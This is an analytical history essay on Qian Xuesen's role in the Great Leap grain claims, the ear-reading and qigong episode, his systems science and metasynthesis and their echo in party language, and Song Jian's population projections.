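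Mao had been pushing for faster growth well before Qian's article. From October 1957 he attacked colleagues who had slowed investment, and in May 1958 Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun had to criticise themselves before the party congress. According to Li Rui, the congress raised the 1962 grain target from 500 billion jin to 700 billion. Yang Jisheng shows in an article on grain during the Leap that the 1957 harvest was about 390 billion jin, 17 per cent more than four years earlier. So Mao and his colleagues were already counting on harvests nearly doubling in five years when Qian published his calculation.

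In August, at Beidaihe, the leaders raised the grain target again, to 1,500 billion jin. The article appeared between the two increases, so it may have contributed to the second. But over the same three months the leaders also raised the 1962 steel target from 30 million tonnes to 100 million, with no calculation from physics to show that China could make that much. The same political enthusiasm probably drove the increases for both grain and steel. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan, told Mao at Lushan that inflated grain yields had set off the steel campaign, though Mao answered that this was not entirely so.

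Provincial officials had also started to report miraculous harvests before Qian wrote. On 8 June, Suiping county in Henan claimed 2,105 jin of wheat per mu, and four days later it claimed about 3,500. *Those things in 1958* (Lao Tian, 2021), a Maoist polemic that blames Mao's colleagues for the disaster, quotes a county history that also dates a record claim in Suiping to before Qian's article. According to an editors' note in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Henan's leader, Wu Zhipu, made his province a testing ground for the Leap with the support of Mao and the central leadership. A later issue of the journal describes how party committees made statistical offices fabricate record harvests to prove that the Leap was politically correct.

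The claims then grew about tenfold. On 19 August, Peking Review (1958), an official weekly for foreign readers, announced that a cooperative in Macheng county, Hubei, had reaped 36,956 jin of early rice per mu. Wu thinks Qian's articles caused this jump by giving officials a scientific excuse. The timing fits, and the figure is suspiciously close to Qian's. But some claims eventually reached hundreds of thousands of jin, far above his ceiling, which suggests that local officials were mainly trying to outdo one another. Zhou Xiaozhou gave Mao a simpler explanation to his face, quoting an old saying that when those above are fond of something, those below will go further.

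Luo Pinghan, a historian at the Central Party School whom Wu quotes, plausibly combines these causes. In his account, Mao wanted to believe the reports but, as a farmer's son, only half did. The article removed his doubt, because a scientist was telling him that such yields were possible in principle.

If that is right, Mao was treating Qian as an independent check on the reports, but Qian was hardly independent. During the Anti-Rightist campaign of 1957 he had denounced his former friend Qian Weichang, a critic of the party, in the People's Daily. In April 1958 the same newspaper carried his confession that bourgeois thinking had made him too pessimistic about the space programme. He now said that no difficulty was insurmountable. The party admitted him that December. Chang could not establish whether he wrote the yield article out of fear, ambition or sincere enthusiasm. In any of these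 cases, some of his optimism came from a campaign that Mao was leading, and Mao then took that optimism as evidence that the campaign was sound.

Nobody corrected the arithmetic in public. Chang quotes a letter, without Qian's name, in which the physicist Fang Lizhi said that the calculation was completely wrong but that no one had the authority and freedom to criticise it, even using physics. Late in 1958 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, checked a reported yield without physics by counting the ears on a clump of rice in a Hunan field that supposedly produced 1,000 jin per mu. He told a leadership meeting that the country did not have as much grain as it was about to announce. Tan Zhenlin, who was in charge of agriculture, asked him what they were supposed to do if he doubted everything.

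### How long the belief lasted

In the second half of 1958 Mao worried about what to do with too much grain. In another book, which Chang cites, Li Rui links this worry to Qian's article and says it led Mao to propose planting crops on only a third of the farmland, resting a third and growing flowers on the rest. Li's dating is careless here, because he says the June article backed harvest figures that the Ministry of Agriculture did not announce until July. The plan did harm. Many districts rushed to adopt it, and in spring 1959 the country sowed 90 million mu less than in 1957, though an extreme shortage of farm labour also contributed.

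Mao began to retreat in November 1958, when he called the first of several meetings to correct the Leap's excesses. In December the leaders still put that year's harvest at 750 billion jin, which they later cut to 480 billion. The true harvest was only about 2.5 per cent larger than that of 1957. By the following April Mao was describing his belief in 10,000-jin fields as a mistake, and on 29 April he wrote to tell officials throughout the country to promise only the yields they could achieve. He admitted that pressure from above had produced many of the lies. In July he doubted that the harvest had grown by even 30 per cent.

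The belief therefore lasted less than a year, and Mao gave it up before the famine reached its worst. This weakens the most serious charge against Qian, which comes from Xu Liangying, a physicist and historian of science. Xu told Chang that the article had a terrible influence on Mao and undoubtedly contributed to a famine that killed between 30 and 70 million people. But the state had already been taking too much grain since the mid-1950s. Yang Jisheng reports that it had to sell more than 40 per cent of its purchases back to the villages each year. Mao also kept defending the Leap after he stopped believing in the miracle yields. On 23 July 1959 he turned on Peng Dehuai, who had written to him about the Leap's failures, and began a campaign against "right opportunists" that made honest reporting dangerous again.

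For some months, Qian probably changed what grain yields Mao thought were possible, a subject on which Mao badly wanted good news. Qian may have made the surplus seem more real and the cut in sown land safer. But the Great Leap Forward, the inflated reports and the seizure of grain would almost certainly have happened without him.

### Ear-reading and the ruling of 1982

When Qian next took up a cause outside his field, he was famous but had less power. In 1976 he had attacked Deng Xiaoping in print and his own superior, General Zhang Aiping, in a wall poster. Both men soon returned to office. Missile scientists told Chang that colleagues then avoided Qian at meetings and that younger men snubbed him.

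In 1979 newspapers reported that Tang Yu, a twelve-year-old boy in Sichuan, could read writing on paper placed behind his ear. Yang Chao, a provincial leader, believed him, and similar children soon turned up all over China. Qian wrote in a magazine that the country had nearly a thousand of them. He suspected a connection with qigong, a family of traditional breathing and movement exercises, and guessed that the most famous doctors of Chinese medicine had all been qigong masters. He urged the government to put more money into brain research, which he said might bring the next great breakthrough in science. The field became known as "human body science", and Qian included it in the general scheme of the sciences he was building on systems theory.

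Around this time Milton Van Dyke, a Stanford professor and former student of Qian's, met him in a hotel. Qian wrote a name or a number on paper, held it above his head and explained that a small boy could "hear" it. Van Dyke nearly asked whether Beijing had no magicians, but said nothing. Another former student, Thomas Adamson, remembered that at Caltech Qian had dismissed as rubbish anything a person could not write down or prove.

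Unlike in 1958, an opponent of some rank in China spoke up. Yu Guangyuan, an economist and philosopher who had helped to run the State Science and Technology Commission, regarded ear-reading as conjuring. He had also translated Friedrich Engels's *Dialectics of Nature*, which includes an essay on Victorian scientists who fell for spiritualist mediums, including Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection. The essay gave Yu an argument that was hard for Communists to dismiss, because Engels had already explained how an eminent scientist could be fooled by a conjuring trick.

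The dispute reached the top of the party in the spring of 1982. In April the Propaganda Department told the press to stop publicising extraordinary powers. On 5 May Qian wrote to Yu Wen, one of the department's deputy heads, and vouched on his "party spirit", meaning his loyalty and honesty as a Communist, that the powers were real, though he conceded that some performers cheated. Officials could not reject the claim without seeming to doubt Qian's word as a party member, even though his pledge was no evidence that the powers existed.

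Hu Yaobang, then the party's leader, settled on a compromise. The subject was not a national research priority, but a small number of people could continue the research. Newspapers should neither promote nor attack it until science had proved it. Although the press rule applied to both sides, it helped the believers more, since they could continue in their laboratories and their own journals, while Yu Guangyuan and other critics needed the press to reach the public.

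David Palmer's *Qigong Fever* (2007) is the standard history of the movement that grew under this protection. The movement's most important patron was General Zhang Zhenhuan, a retired official from the defence science establishment in which Qian had made his career. During the 1980s qigong masters attracted tens of millions of followers, and many of the masters cited the scientists' research as proof of their powers. The protection weakened after Zhang died in 1994. That December the Central Committee and the State Council issued a directive on popular science that condemned pseudoscience, and critics found it easier to publish. In April 1999 about 10,000 followers of the qigong movement Falun Gong gathered outside the leaders' compound in Beijing. The government banned Falun Gong in July and then broke up the other large qigong organisations.

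Some officials clearly believed in the powers, among them Yang Chao and Zhang Zhenhuan. The evidence suggests that the top leaders merely tolerated the research. A leader convinced that children could read sealed messages would have wanted to use them for espionage, and would hardly have left the subject off the list of research priorities. Hu's ruling makes more sense if he could not judge the claim and did not want to humiliate Qian. Letting a few laboratories continue also cost little, and American and Soviet agencies were paying for similar experiments at the time.

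The leaders do not seem to have held the episode against Qian either. In October 1991, while human body science still had protectors, the government gave him the highest honour a Chinese scientist could receive. The China Association for Science and Technology then told the country's scientists to learn from his "rigorous scientific attitude".

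## Qian Xuesen's systems science in the language of party leaders

While Qian Xuesen was defending ear-reading, he was also developing a theory of how to run a country. The theory grew out of missile guidance, and by 1991 he was asking China's leaders to plan all of society through one central design office, which they never created. But party leaders now routinely describe difficult policies as "systems engineering", and some foreign analysts conclude that Qian's ideas shape how China is governed.

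### From steering missiles to steering society

Qian wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) while the American government was preventing him from leaving the country. He had encountered cybernetics in his missile work, according to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics*. Instruments in a guided missile measure its speed and pitch, a controller works out a correction, motors move the fins, and the instruments measure again. Qian later gave a patriotic reason for taking up the subject, saying that he expected China to recover one day and then need the newest science to industrialise faster (quoted in Song Yurong and Lü Chengdong, 2024, *钱学森系统工程思想的历史启迪和现实意义*, "The historical lessons and present significance of Qian Xuesen's systems engineering thought"). But he had also lost his security clearance in 1950, so he could no longer do secret work on rockets, whereas the mathematics of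 feedback was open to anyone.

The simplest kind of feedback corrects an error at a rate proportional to its size. If *e* is the error and *k* the strength of the correction, then d*e*/d*t* = −*ke*, and the error shrinks towards zero however strong the correction is. If measurements arrive late by a time τ, the equation becomes d*e*/d*t* = −*ke*(*t* − τ), and the error dies away only if *k*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. For example, if a government gets its statistics two years late and corrects a shortfall at a rate of 0.5 per year, *k*τ is 1 and the swings fade. If it doubles the rate, *k*τ is 2 and each overcorrection is larger than the last. Qian devoted a chapter to time lags. A missile's instruments return measurements within a fraction of a second, but a country's leaders depend on reports from officials, which come late and, as in 1958, may be false.

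Engineering cybernetics is about steering a machine, and systems engineering is about organising the people who build it, though Palladium treats them as two names for one field. *向钱学森院士学习* (*Learning from Academician Qian Xuesen*, 2001), a tribute for Qian's ninetieth birthday, traces his systems engineering to his experience in the work he was given. On 27 September 1978, Qian, Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun published "The Technology of Organisational Management: Systems Engineering" in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. They presented systems engineering as a scientific method for planning, designing, making, testing and using systems of every kind.

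Their model was the overall design department of a missile programme. Such a department decides what the whole missile must do and settles conflicts between the teams, which it generally leaves to design the parts. If the guidance engineers want heavier instruments, for example, the department works out how much range the missile would lose and whether the extra accuracy is worth it. China had learned the value of this coordination from the Dongfeng-2's failure in 1962. Qian now wanted to regulate the country's industry and agriculture in the same way, although he admitted that this would take "incredibly powerful computers".

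The article was well timed. In March 1978 Deng Xiaoping had told a national science conference that science and technology were productive forces, which restored scientists' political respectability. According to Palladium, the government was also cutting the defence budget, so defence scientists had to show that they were useful for something else, and they offered to help plan society. In 1979 Qian and the economist Wu Jiapei published an article on "social engineering", which they described as the technology of organising and managing socialist construction. Qian's protégé Song Jian was already applying cybernetics to population.

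### Systems that equations cannot capture

Over the next decade Qian became more doubtful that engineers' equations could describe a society. *The Formation of the Concept "Open Complex Giant System"* (2004) traces this change through his lectures, papers and letters, as his term went from "giant systems" to "complex giant systems" and finally to "open complex giant systems". He published the full idea with the systems engineer Yu Jingyuan and the computer scientist Dai Ruwei in the Chinese journal *Ziran Zazhi* in 1990.

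A system is giant if it has an enormous number of parts. It is complex if its parts are of many kinds, occupy many levels and interact in intricate ways, and it is open if it exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings. The air in a room is giant but simple, because its molecules are so alike that physicists can predict its pressure from averages. Averages work much less well for a society, because its members differ, remember what happened to them and react to the government's plans. Qian also counted the human body and the geographical environment as open complex giant systems.

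In a passage that the Peking University geographer Ma Ainai quotes in an essay on his thought, Qian therefore wrote that one could make only fairly short-term predictions about such systems, and after a time would have to observe them again and adjust the method. He accepted this as a limitation of his theory. By then Song Jian had projected China's population a century ahead.

Qian was less careful about the other conclusions he drew from complexity. JPRS's *Science & Technology China S&T Policy* (1991), a US government collection of translations, includes a People's Daily article of 31 December 1990 on his views. He objected to dividing a problem into ever smaller pieces until each one can be solved, a habit he traced to Francis Bacon. He argued that dividing a truly complex problem loses what matters about it. So he thought planners should consider energy, chemicals, metals and building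 materials together, since the slag from one industry can be another's raw material.

That is sensible, but Qian went on to discuss cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, which most physicists had dismissed within months of its announcement in 1989. He said that Chinese tests had found it too, and that a strange effect deserved research even if it had occurred only once or twice. He also said that some people had inexplicable "idiosyncrasies", which is probably the translator's word for paranormal powers. A system's complexity may explain why nobody has a good theory of it, but it is no reason to believe a particular strange report about it.

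### How metasynthesis works

If no set of equations can describe a society, planners need another way to study it. Qian and his two co-authors proposed "metasynthesis from the qualitative to the quantitative", which uses expert judgment, data and computer models to correct one another over several rounds. In *The Practice of Meta-synthesis* (2006), Qian Zhenye, Yang Guangyao and colleagues describe using it to study whether and how China should send people into space.

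On a question like this, the organisers would first bring together rocket engineers, doctors, economists and military officers. The group discusses the problem and reaches an informed but preliminary opinion, perhaps that a small capsule would suit China better than a reusable shuttle. Modellers then turn that opinion into quantities, such as annual cost, weight in orbit and the chance of losing a crew, and collect whatever data they can find. A computer calculates the consequences of several possible programmes.

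The experts then examine the results. If the model's estimate for the capsule is far below what the Soviet and American ones cost, an engineer may object that the model leaves out the tracking ships. The modellers add the ships and run it again. An economist may then ask what happens if the budget shrinks in the fifth year. The rounds continue until the experts think the numbers are sound, by which time they have confirmed, changed or abandoned the first judgement.

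Qian Zhenye and colleagues concluded that China could not stay out of human spaceflight, but should start with a capsule and develop steadily rather than attempt it on a grand scale. They warned that China would get into trouble if it rushed to catch up and would lose its chance if it hesitated too long. The leadership approved a capsule programme in September 1992, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003. But Qian Zhenye's team published its account in 2006, among papers honouring Qian Xuesen's 95th birthday, so it is weak evidence of what persuaded the leaders. A committee could also have reached the same conclusion without a computer.

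The method's main weakness is that it stops when the experts agree, and they may agree because the evidence has convinced them, because they are tired, or because the most eminent person spoke first. The modellers also keep adjusting the model until the experts accept it, so the final numbers may simply be the experts' original opinion expressed as precise figures. An organiser could guard against this by recording the first judgements, holding later votes in secret and checking the forecasts against events. Without such checks, metasynthesis would have done little to stop Qian's mistake about grain.

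The approach works better where planners have plenty of past data. *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang, Zheng and Liu, 2021) reports that Yu Jingyuan's group at the 710 Institute, a systems institute in the space industry, used it to study price subsidies, pricing and wages. Economists can use old records to estimate how families respond when rice gets more expensive. China had no records of its own human spaceflights in 1992, so planners had to rely more on the experts' judgement.

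In 1992 Qian proposed a permanent setting for the method, the "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering", where networked computers would give a group of experts the data and models they needed. Gu and Tang (2003), in *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach*, describe this as an attempt to use advances in information technology. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation report some successful applications, but say that the technology of the time and poor understanding of the idea limited its use. They also cite Miao Dongsheng of Renmin University, who thinks the method focuses too much on applications and still lacks a theoretical system.

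### An overall design department for the country

Qian wanted the state to have an overall design department, like the one in a missile programme, that would use metasynthesis. He hinted at this in the People's Daily in December 1990. He said industrial experts understood their own fields, but somebody had to consider the country's needs into the middle of the twenty-first century and beyond. He thought China should have about 200 "masters" of science and technology who could weigh economic, political and social questions together.

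Early in 1991 Qian took the proposal to the Politburo Standing Committee, then under Jiang Zemin. Yu Jingyuan wrote decades later that the leaders had thought highly of it, but that the proposed department still did not exist.

The leaders probably had several reasons for praising the idea but not acting on it, though none is on record as giving one. Missile designers are given a goal, such as carrying a warhead of a given weight a given distance, but a country has many conflicting goals, and it is politicians' job to choose between them. A department that really designed the whole would have taken over much of the Politburo's work, even if it only advised. China also already had a State Planning Commission, whose officials were unlikely to welcome a rival. In October 1992 the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its aim, which meant less detailed planning from the centre.

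The proposed department's duties also kept growing. Ma's essay includes a chart of Qian's design with ten fields of work, among them democracy, law, the economy, physical fitness, ideology and the environment. After Qian approved of Ma's 1996 article on geographical construction, Ma enlarged the list to 16 fields and later to 23, adding the military and the media. In one version, Ma labels the department the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission's successor. But Ma also writes that the state could become leaner if it reformed along Qian's lines, which suggests that it has not.

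The systems China did build were smaller. One was a prototype workshop hall for macroeconomic decisions, which *Metasynthetic engineering*, a page on a data science website, describes as a trial. Wang and colleagues list others, including one at the National Defence University for military strategy, one for simulating responses to catastrophes, and a water-management platform at a space-industry academy. Each is a tool that one ministry or institute might use, and none coordinates the state.

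### What the leaders took

Some twenty years after Qian's briefing, the party did create a high-level body for the "overall design" of reform, a leading group that would also coordinate reform and see that officials carried it out. In November 2013 Xi Jinping told the Central Committee that deepening reform was a complex piece of systems engineering, too much for one or even several departments, and so needed leadership at a higher level. The Chinese phrase for "overall design", *zongti sheji*, is also in the name of Qian's department.

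Xi has since given the idea a place in party doctrine. In 2020 the Central Committee made adherence to a "systems concept" one of the principles of the next five-year plan. In his report to the October 2022 party congress, Xi listed the concept among the essentials of the party's way of thinking. He also told officials to improve their "systems thinking" and six other kinds of thinking, including strategic and dialectical.

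*A Complex Systems Engineering Undertaking* (2024), from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, makes the fullest case in English that such language comes from Qian. It follows his career as a systems scientist, then examines the theories behind the leaders' talk of systems and the tools they have for "holistic governance". It concludes that his ideas have had "a profound impact on generations of CCP leaders".

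They also note that some Chinese scholars dislike Qian's use of Marxist philosophy, doubt that China needed its own school of systems engineering, or treat the subject as a branch of mathematics. They say little about these disagreements, partly because they think Qian's ideas were the ones that influenced the leaders. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it means they chose their material partly by assuming that the influence was real.

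Other writers see Qian's influence in "social management", the party's term for keeping order and heading off unrest. In 2018 the journalist Mara Hvistendahl argued in the magazine *Science* that his work had set China's mass surveillance in motion. In her 2017 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Samantha Hoffman argued that the party manages society as a complex system and aims for something like the automatic self-regulation of a nervous system. Surveillance does resemble feedback, in that cameras and local monitors detect a problem, officials respond, and the monitors check again. There are also some direct links, since Wang and colleagues list Song Gang of Peking University among the scholars applying metasynthesis to "smart cities", which collect data of this kind.

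But a police force can want more information without having a theory of feedback. The party was registering households and organising neighbourhood committees in the 1950s, long before Qian wrote about society, and other governments have bought similar cameras without reading his work. His followers may well have influenced how engineers design these systems, but it is much less likely that the leaders wanted surveillance because of him.

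The best evidence that Qian influenced a top leader is what Hu Jintao said when he visited Qian on 19 January 2008. According to state media, Hu said he had read Qian's work on systems engineering at the Central Party School in the early 1980s. He praised its emphasis on grasping a complex problem as a whole, which he called very original, and connected this with his own policy of "scientific development". Hu would have praised a 96-year-old national hero out of courtesy in any case, but he did not have to say where and when he had read the work, so he probably did read it and remember it. He did not say that his policy came from it, and as a hydraulic engineer he had probably met similar ideas elsewhere.

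Xi pays no such tribute in his major statements on the subject. Neither his 2013 speech on reform nor his 2022 report mentions Qian. In 2022 he justified the systems concept by saying that all things are connected and depend on one another, which is ordinary Marxist doctrine. Stalin's 1938 textbook account of dialectical materialism begins with the same point, and the Politburo held a study session on dialectical materialism in January 2015. Mao told officials in 1957 to plan for the whole and take every interest into account. Chen Yun, the economic planner, wanted a "comprehensive balance" between the parts of the economy, much as Soviet planners did.

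Qian had drawn on the same tradition. In the People's Daily article, he said that the core of Mao Zedong Thought was to understand a problem as a whole and grasp its key points, and that foreign theorists of complexity went wrong because they lacked "Marxist wisdom". The article opens its first topic with a speech by Jiang Zemin. Qian may have been sincere, and the 2001 tribute reports that he publicly declared that all modern sciences belonged under Marxist philosophy. Either way, a leader who liked these ideas was partly hearing the party's own doctrine from a famous scientist.

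The phrase "systems engineering" has also become a cliché. When Chinese officials call rural education or rubbish collection systems engineering, they usually mean that the job is complicated and several agencies must cooperate. Xi's sentence of 2013 means roughly the same. Qian would have put technical specialists at the centre and given them computers. The leading group Xi created, which he chaired, consisted of politicians, and nothing public suggests that they ran models through repeated rounds of expert criticism before deciding.

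Qian still had some influence. Marxists had long said that everything was connected, but they did not call this systems engineering until people like Qian made the term popular. He was its most prominent Chinese advocate, and it has remained in use for many years since his death. Two people who joined the Politburo in 2022 had risen through the space programme, where overall design is an everyday practice. Qian probably gave the leaders a scientific name for the central coordination they already favoured, and perhaps some extra confidence that it could work. He may have influenced Hu a little more than that.

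Using the language of systems science does not give leaders the ability to manage the state as a system. Palladium argues that Qian repeatedly overestimated how well the state was organised because he saw it from Beijing. A leader who describes reform as a system can still receive false reports from the provinces, like those Mao received.

### People and computers thinking together

Qian's systems theory also gave him a view of artificial intelligence. In the early 1980s he proposed a science of thinking, *siwei kexue*, which his followers translate as "noetic science". It became one of the 11 branches in his scheme of all knowledge. *Qian Xuesen's Contemporary System of Science and Technology and Meta-synthesis* (Yu, 2001) lays out this scheme as a grid, with basic theory, technical science and applied technology in each branch.

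Qian divided thinking into logical thinking, thinking in images, and sudden inspiration. Computers could already do a good deal of logic, but they were poor at the kind of thinking people use to recognise a face or sense that a plan will fail. He expected the next breakthrough to come from studying that kind of thinking, and he hoped that noetic science would give AI the theoretical foundation it lacked.

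In the meantime, Qian thought it a mistake to aim for a machine that would think alone. According to Dai Ruwei, he believed researchers should build intelligent systems that combined people and machines. Machines would calculate, search and remember, while people would supply the broad judgement and stay in charge. Metasynthesis applies this division of labour to policy, and the page on metasynthetic engineering describes it as "human-centered" and "human-machine-cooperative".

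Late in 1992 Qian Xuesen began to call the larger aim "metasynthetic wisdom" (*dacheng zhihui*), a union of human thought, knowledge and stored information. *On Qian Xuesen's Theory of Metasynthetic Wisdom* (Qian Xuemin 2002) explains that people would still have to work hard to acquire broad knowledge, and could not leave it to the computer. Qian Xuesen thought children could start school at four and reach the level of a master's degree by 18. He also thought a person with the right education and a computer could master a new specialty in a week, though Ma, a great admirer of his, found this a little ambitious.

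Dai did most to bring these ideas into Chinese AI research. As a young man he helped translate *Engineering Cybernetics* into Chinese, and he later worked at the Institute of Automation on pattern recognition, including of handwritten Chinese characters. In 1994 he lectured to the Academy on intelligence science as a combination of people and machines. In January 1997 he and Song Jian chaired a meeting near Beijing on open complex giant systems. Ma says nearly 50 experts attended, including the AI researcher Zhang Bo. Dai summarised the programme of Qian, his teacher, in *Qian Xuesen's View on Metasynthetic Engineering* (2001), and in 2007 he and Qian published a book on metasynthetic wisdom in cyberspace.

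Younger researchers continued the work. Cao Longbing wrote a book with Dai on "open complex intelligent systems" and took the approach to the University of Technology Sydney, where he applied it to data science. Wang Danli, who had worked with Dai on how groups of experts reach agreement, was the lead author of the 2021 review from the Institute of Automation. She and her colleagues think that big data, cloud computing and AI have revived interest in the workshop hall. But the tradition remains small, and China's large language models are based on deep learning, which developed without visible help from metasynthesis.

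*From Metasynthesis to Emergent Engineering* (2026) argues that Qian's method lacked the computational tools it needed, and tries to extend his ideas to large models. The extension is plausible, because a language model can read thousands of documents and draft the initial judgements that once had to come from a panel of experts. But this also weakens one of Qian's reasons for keeping people in charge. He gave them the leading role largely because they could do kinds of thinking that machines could not, and someone who accepted only that reason would have to give machines a larger role as they improved. Qian does not seem to have worried that a capable machine might escape human control.

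## Song Jian's population model

In the late 1970s Song Jian treated China's population as something to control, and calculated its size over the next hundred years at different birth rates. His best-known result was that China would have about 4.26 billion people in 2080 if women kept having three children each. His arithmetic was sound, but his data were weak and he assumed that birth rates change only when a government changes them.

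### From missile guidance to birth rates

Song joined the Communist army at 14 and went to the Soviet Union in 1953. In Moscow he studied under A. A. Feldbaum, a pioneer of time-optimal control, the mathematics of getting a machine from one state to another as fast as its motors allow. After the Sino-Soviet split, Song took charge of control systems at the missile academy. Qian thought Song was a better theorist than he was and chose him to co-write the revised edition of *Engineering Cybernetics*. When Red Guards ransacked Song's home during the Cultural Revolution, Zhou Enlai put him on a list of about fifty scientists to protect, and Song went to work at a launch site in the desert.

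Song's interest in population seems to have begun in a Dutch bar. In *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Waning tells the story as the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder remembers it. In the spring of 1975, a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at the Twente University of Technology. Huibert Kwakernaak, the professor of control theory, was away, so Olsder, who had just finished his doctorate, looked after Song. When they ran out of conversation, Olsder took him for a beer and described his group's work on population growth, which interested Song at once.

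Olsder's group had imagined an island with no migration and an undesirable age structure, perhaps too many old people, and asked how to correct it. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* quotes the paper Olsder co-wrote, in which the population must be "steered" as quickly as possible from one age profile to another by choosing a suitable birth rate. Song, a former student of Feldbaum's, was already familiar with this kind of problem in the control of machines.

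The two men met again in 1978 in Helsinki, at a congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. *La política china de un solo hijo (1980)*, by the mathematician Bacaër (2021), reports that Song noticed there that several European researchers were applying control theory to population. They hoped that strict birth control could avert the disasters forecast in *The Limits to Growth*. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written that report in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the planet's future. The team simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and concluded that growth would probably end in collapse within a century if the trends continued.

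Later writers have simplified this story. Ridley, in *A missile scientist and the "Limits to Growth"*, sets the beer in Helsinki instead, calls that Song's first visit to the West, and says that *The Limits to Growth* was based on Olsder's kind of modelling. By Olsder's own account, the influence went the other way, from the Club of Rome to the Dutch group.

It is debatable how much Song owed to the Dutch or the Club of Rome. Greenhalgh, in *Missile Science, Population Science*, says he "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work, while *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* questions how much the Club had to do with Chinese policy at all. The mathematics suggests that their influence was limited. Song's main equation dates from 1926, and Bacaër says that Song's team derived it independently, at a time when Chinese scientists had little contact with the rest of the world. The equation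 has no variables for food, pollution or industry, so it is not a version of the model in *The Limits to Growth*. Song could have taken the idea of treating the birth rate as a control, like the angle of a missile's fins, from the Dutch, and a reason to act quickly from the Club of Rome.

Song also changed the problem from correcting the mix of ages on Olsder's island to controlling the size of China's population, which he saw as too large.

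### The equation

Song worked with Yu Jingyuan, later Qian's co-author on complex systems, and the computer scientist Li Guangyuan. Their model follows people by age. Let *P*(*x*, *t*) be the number of people aged *x* at time *t*, and *m*(*x*) the death rate at that age. The people who are 31 next year are the people who are 30 now, minus those who die in between. In continuous time this becomes the McKendrick equation, after the Scottish physician who published it:

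∂*P*/∂*t* + ∂*P*/∂*x* = −*m*(*x*) *P*(*x*, *t*)

The first term is the rate at which the number of people of a given age changes over time. The second is the rate at which the number changes with age at a given moment. Together they give the rate at which a group of people changes in size as it grows older, and the right-hand side accounts for deaths.

The equation also needs a starting population and a supply of babies. The starting population, *P*₀(*x*), was China's age structure in 1978. The babies come from the birth condition:

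*P*(0, *t*) = *b*(*t*) *f* ∫ *h*(*x*) *P*(*x*, *t*) d*x*

Here *P*(0, *t*) is the number of people aged zero, which represents births at time *t*. The share of babies who are girls is *f*, which the team put at 0.487. Multiplying the number of people aged *x* by *f* gives roughly the number of women of that age. The function *h*(*x*) describes how childbearing is spread over a woman's life and adds up to one over all ages. The integral adds up the births to mothers of every age. The total fertility rate, *b*(*t*), is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current age-specific birth rates. If *b* is 3 and a tenth of childbearing happens at age 27, then a hundred women aged 27 have 30 babies that year.

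Song's team took *f*, *h* and *m* from sample surveys and left them alone, so *b* was the only quantity a government could change.

From the same ingredients they calculated a critical fertility rate, *b*\*, at which each generation exactly replaces itself:

*b*\* = 1 / [*f* ∫ *h*(*x*) exp(−∫₀ˣ *m*(*y*) d*y*) d*x*]

The exponential is the chance that a newborn survives to age *x*, where *y* stands for each age up to *x*. Averaged over the ages at which women have children, that chance was just under 94 per cent in the team's data. Dividing 1 by 0.487 and then by this chance gives 2.19 children per woman. If fertility stays above *b*\* for ever, the population grows without limit, and if it stays below, the population eventually dies out. *Song Jian* (2008), an official profile in China Daily, credits him with a theory of a "bidirectional limit" on fertility, which probably refers to this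 result.

The team ran the model in one-year steps over a hundred years, for ages up to 90. Each projection required a table of about 9,000 entries, which was tedious by hand but easy for a computer. Few people in China outside the military could use a computer in 1979, so civilian demographers who understood the method would still have struggled to match the team's output.

### Four billion people

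The table shows the team's projections as Bacaër reports them. Each assumes that fertility stays constant from 1980, when the population was about 980 million, until 2080.

| Children per woman | Highest population before 2080 | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (the rate in 1975) | none, still growing | 4.26 billion |
| 2.3 (the team's figure for 1978) | none, still growing | 2.12 billion |
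| 2.0 | 1.53 billion, about 2050 | slightly below the peak |
| 1.5 | 1.17 billion, about 2030 | falling |
| 1.0 | 1.05 billion, about 2000 | falling, after returning to the 1978 level in 2025 |

A rough calculation shows where the first figure comes from. At three children per woman, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.19, or about 1.37, times as large as the one before. If mothers give birth at 28 on average, the population rises from 980 million to 1.34 billion after one generation, 1.84 billion after two and 2.52 billion after three, in 2064. Another 16 years of growth brings the total to about 3 billion in 2080.

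The other 1.2 billion come from China's young population. After decades of large families, the country had many more children than old people in 1978, so for a long time births would outnumber deaths by more than the generation count implies. Demographers call this momentum. It also explains why the population grows by more than half in the projection with two children per woman, although two is below replacement. Momentum was the most useful result of the mathematics, because a young country keeps growing for decades after couples start having two children, and it is easy to assume that growth stops right away.

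Sources differ on the year by which Song projected that China's population would reach four billion. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Kanebridge News gives 4.26 billion by 2080, as Bacaër does. According to China Daily, Song discovered in 1977 that the population had grown by 2.5 per cent a year for ten years, and concluded that it would pass 1.4 billion by 2000 and reach four billion by 2050. China Daily's figures are inconsistent, because at 2.5 per cent a year the 950 million people of 1977 would have become almost 1.7 billion by 2000 and 5.8 billion by 2050.

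The profile's writer probably attached the 2080 result to the wrong year. At three children per woman, a population eventually grows by about 1.1 per cent a year. Working back at that rate from 4.26 billion in 2080 gives about 3 billion in 2050, which matches the 2050 figure that Song and Li published in 1980. The 1.4 billion for 2000 fits the same projection. The 1977 date is harder to judge. It is earlier than the Helsinki congress, after which Bacaër says the project began, but Song could have been thinking about the subject since his visit to Twente.

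Many retellings also leave out that the projection of four billion was based on fertility staying at its 1975 level. The team estimated that fertility had already fallen to 2.3 children per woman in 1978, and at that rate the population in 2080 would be half as large.

### The optimal population

Song's group used the equation to project China's population at different fertility rates, but they used a separate and much simpler calculation to decide how large the population ought to be. They estimated how much food and fresh water China could provide a century later, assumed that people would by then eat and drink about as much as people in rich countries, and divided the supply by the amount per person. They concluded that China should have no more than 700 million people, and usually gave a figure of 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of the population at the time. The economist Tian Xueyuan,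 who worked with Song, reached a similar range by estimating how many workers a modern Chinese economy would need.

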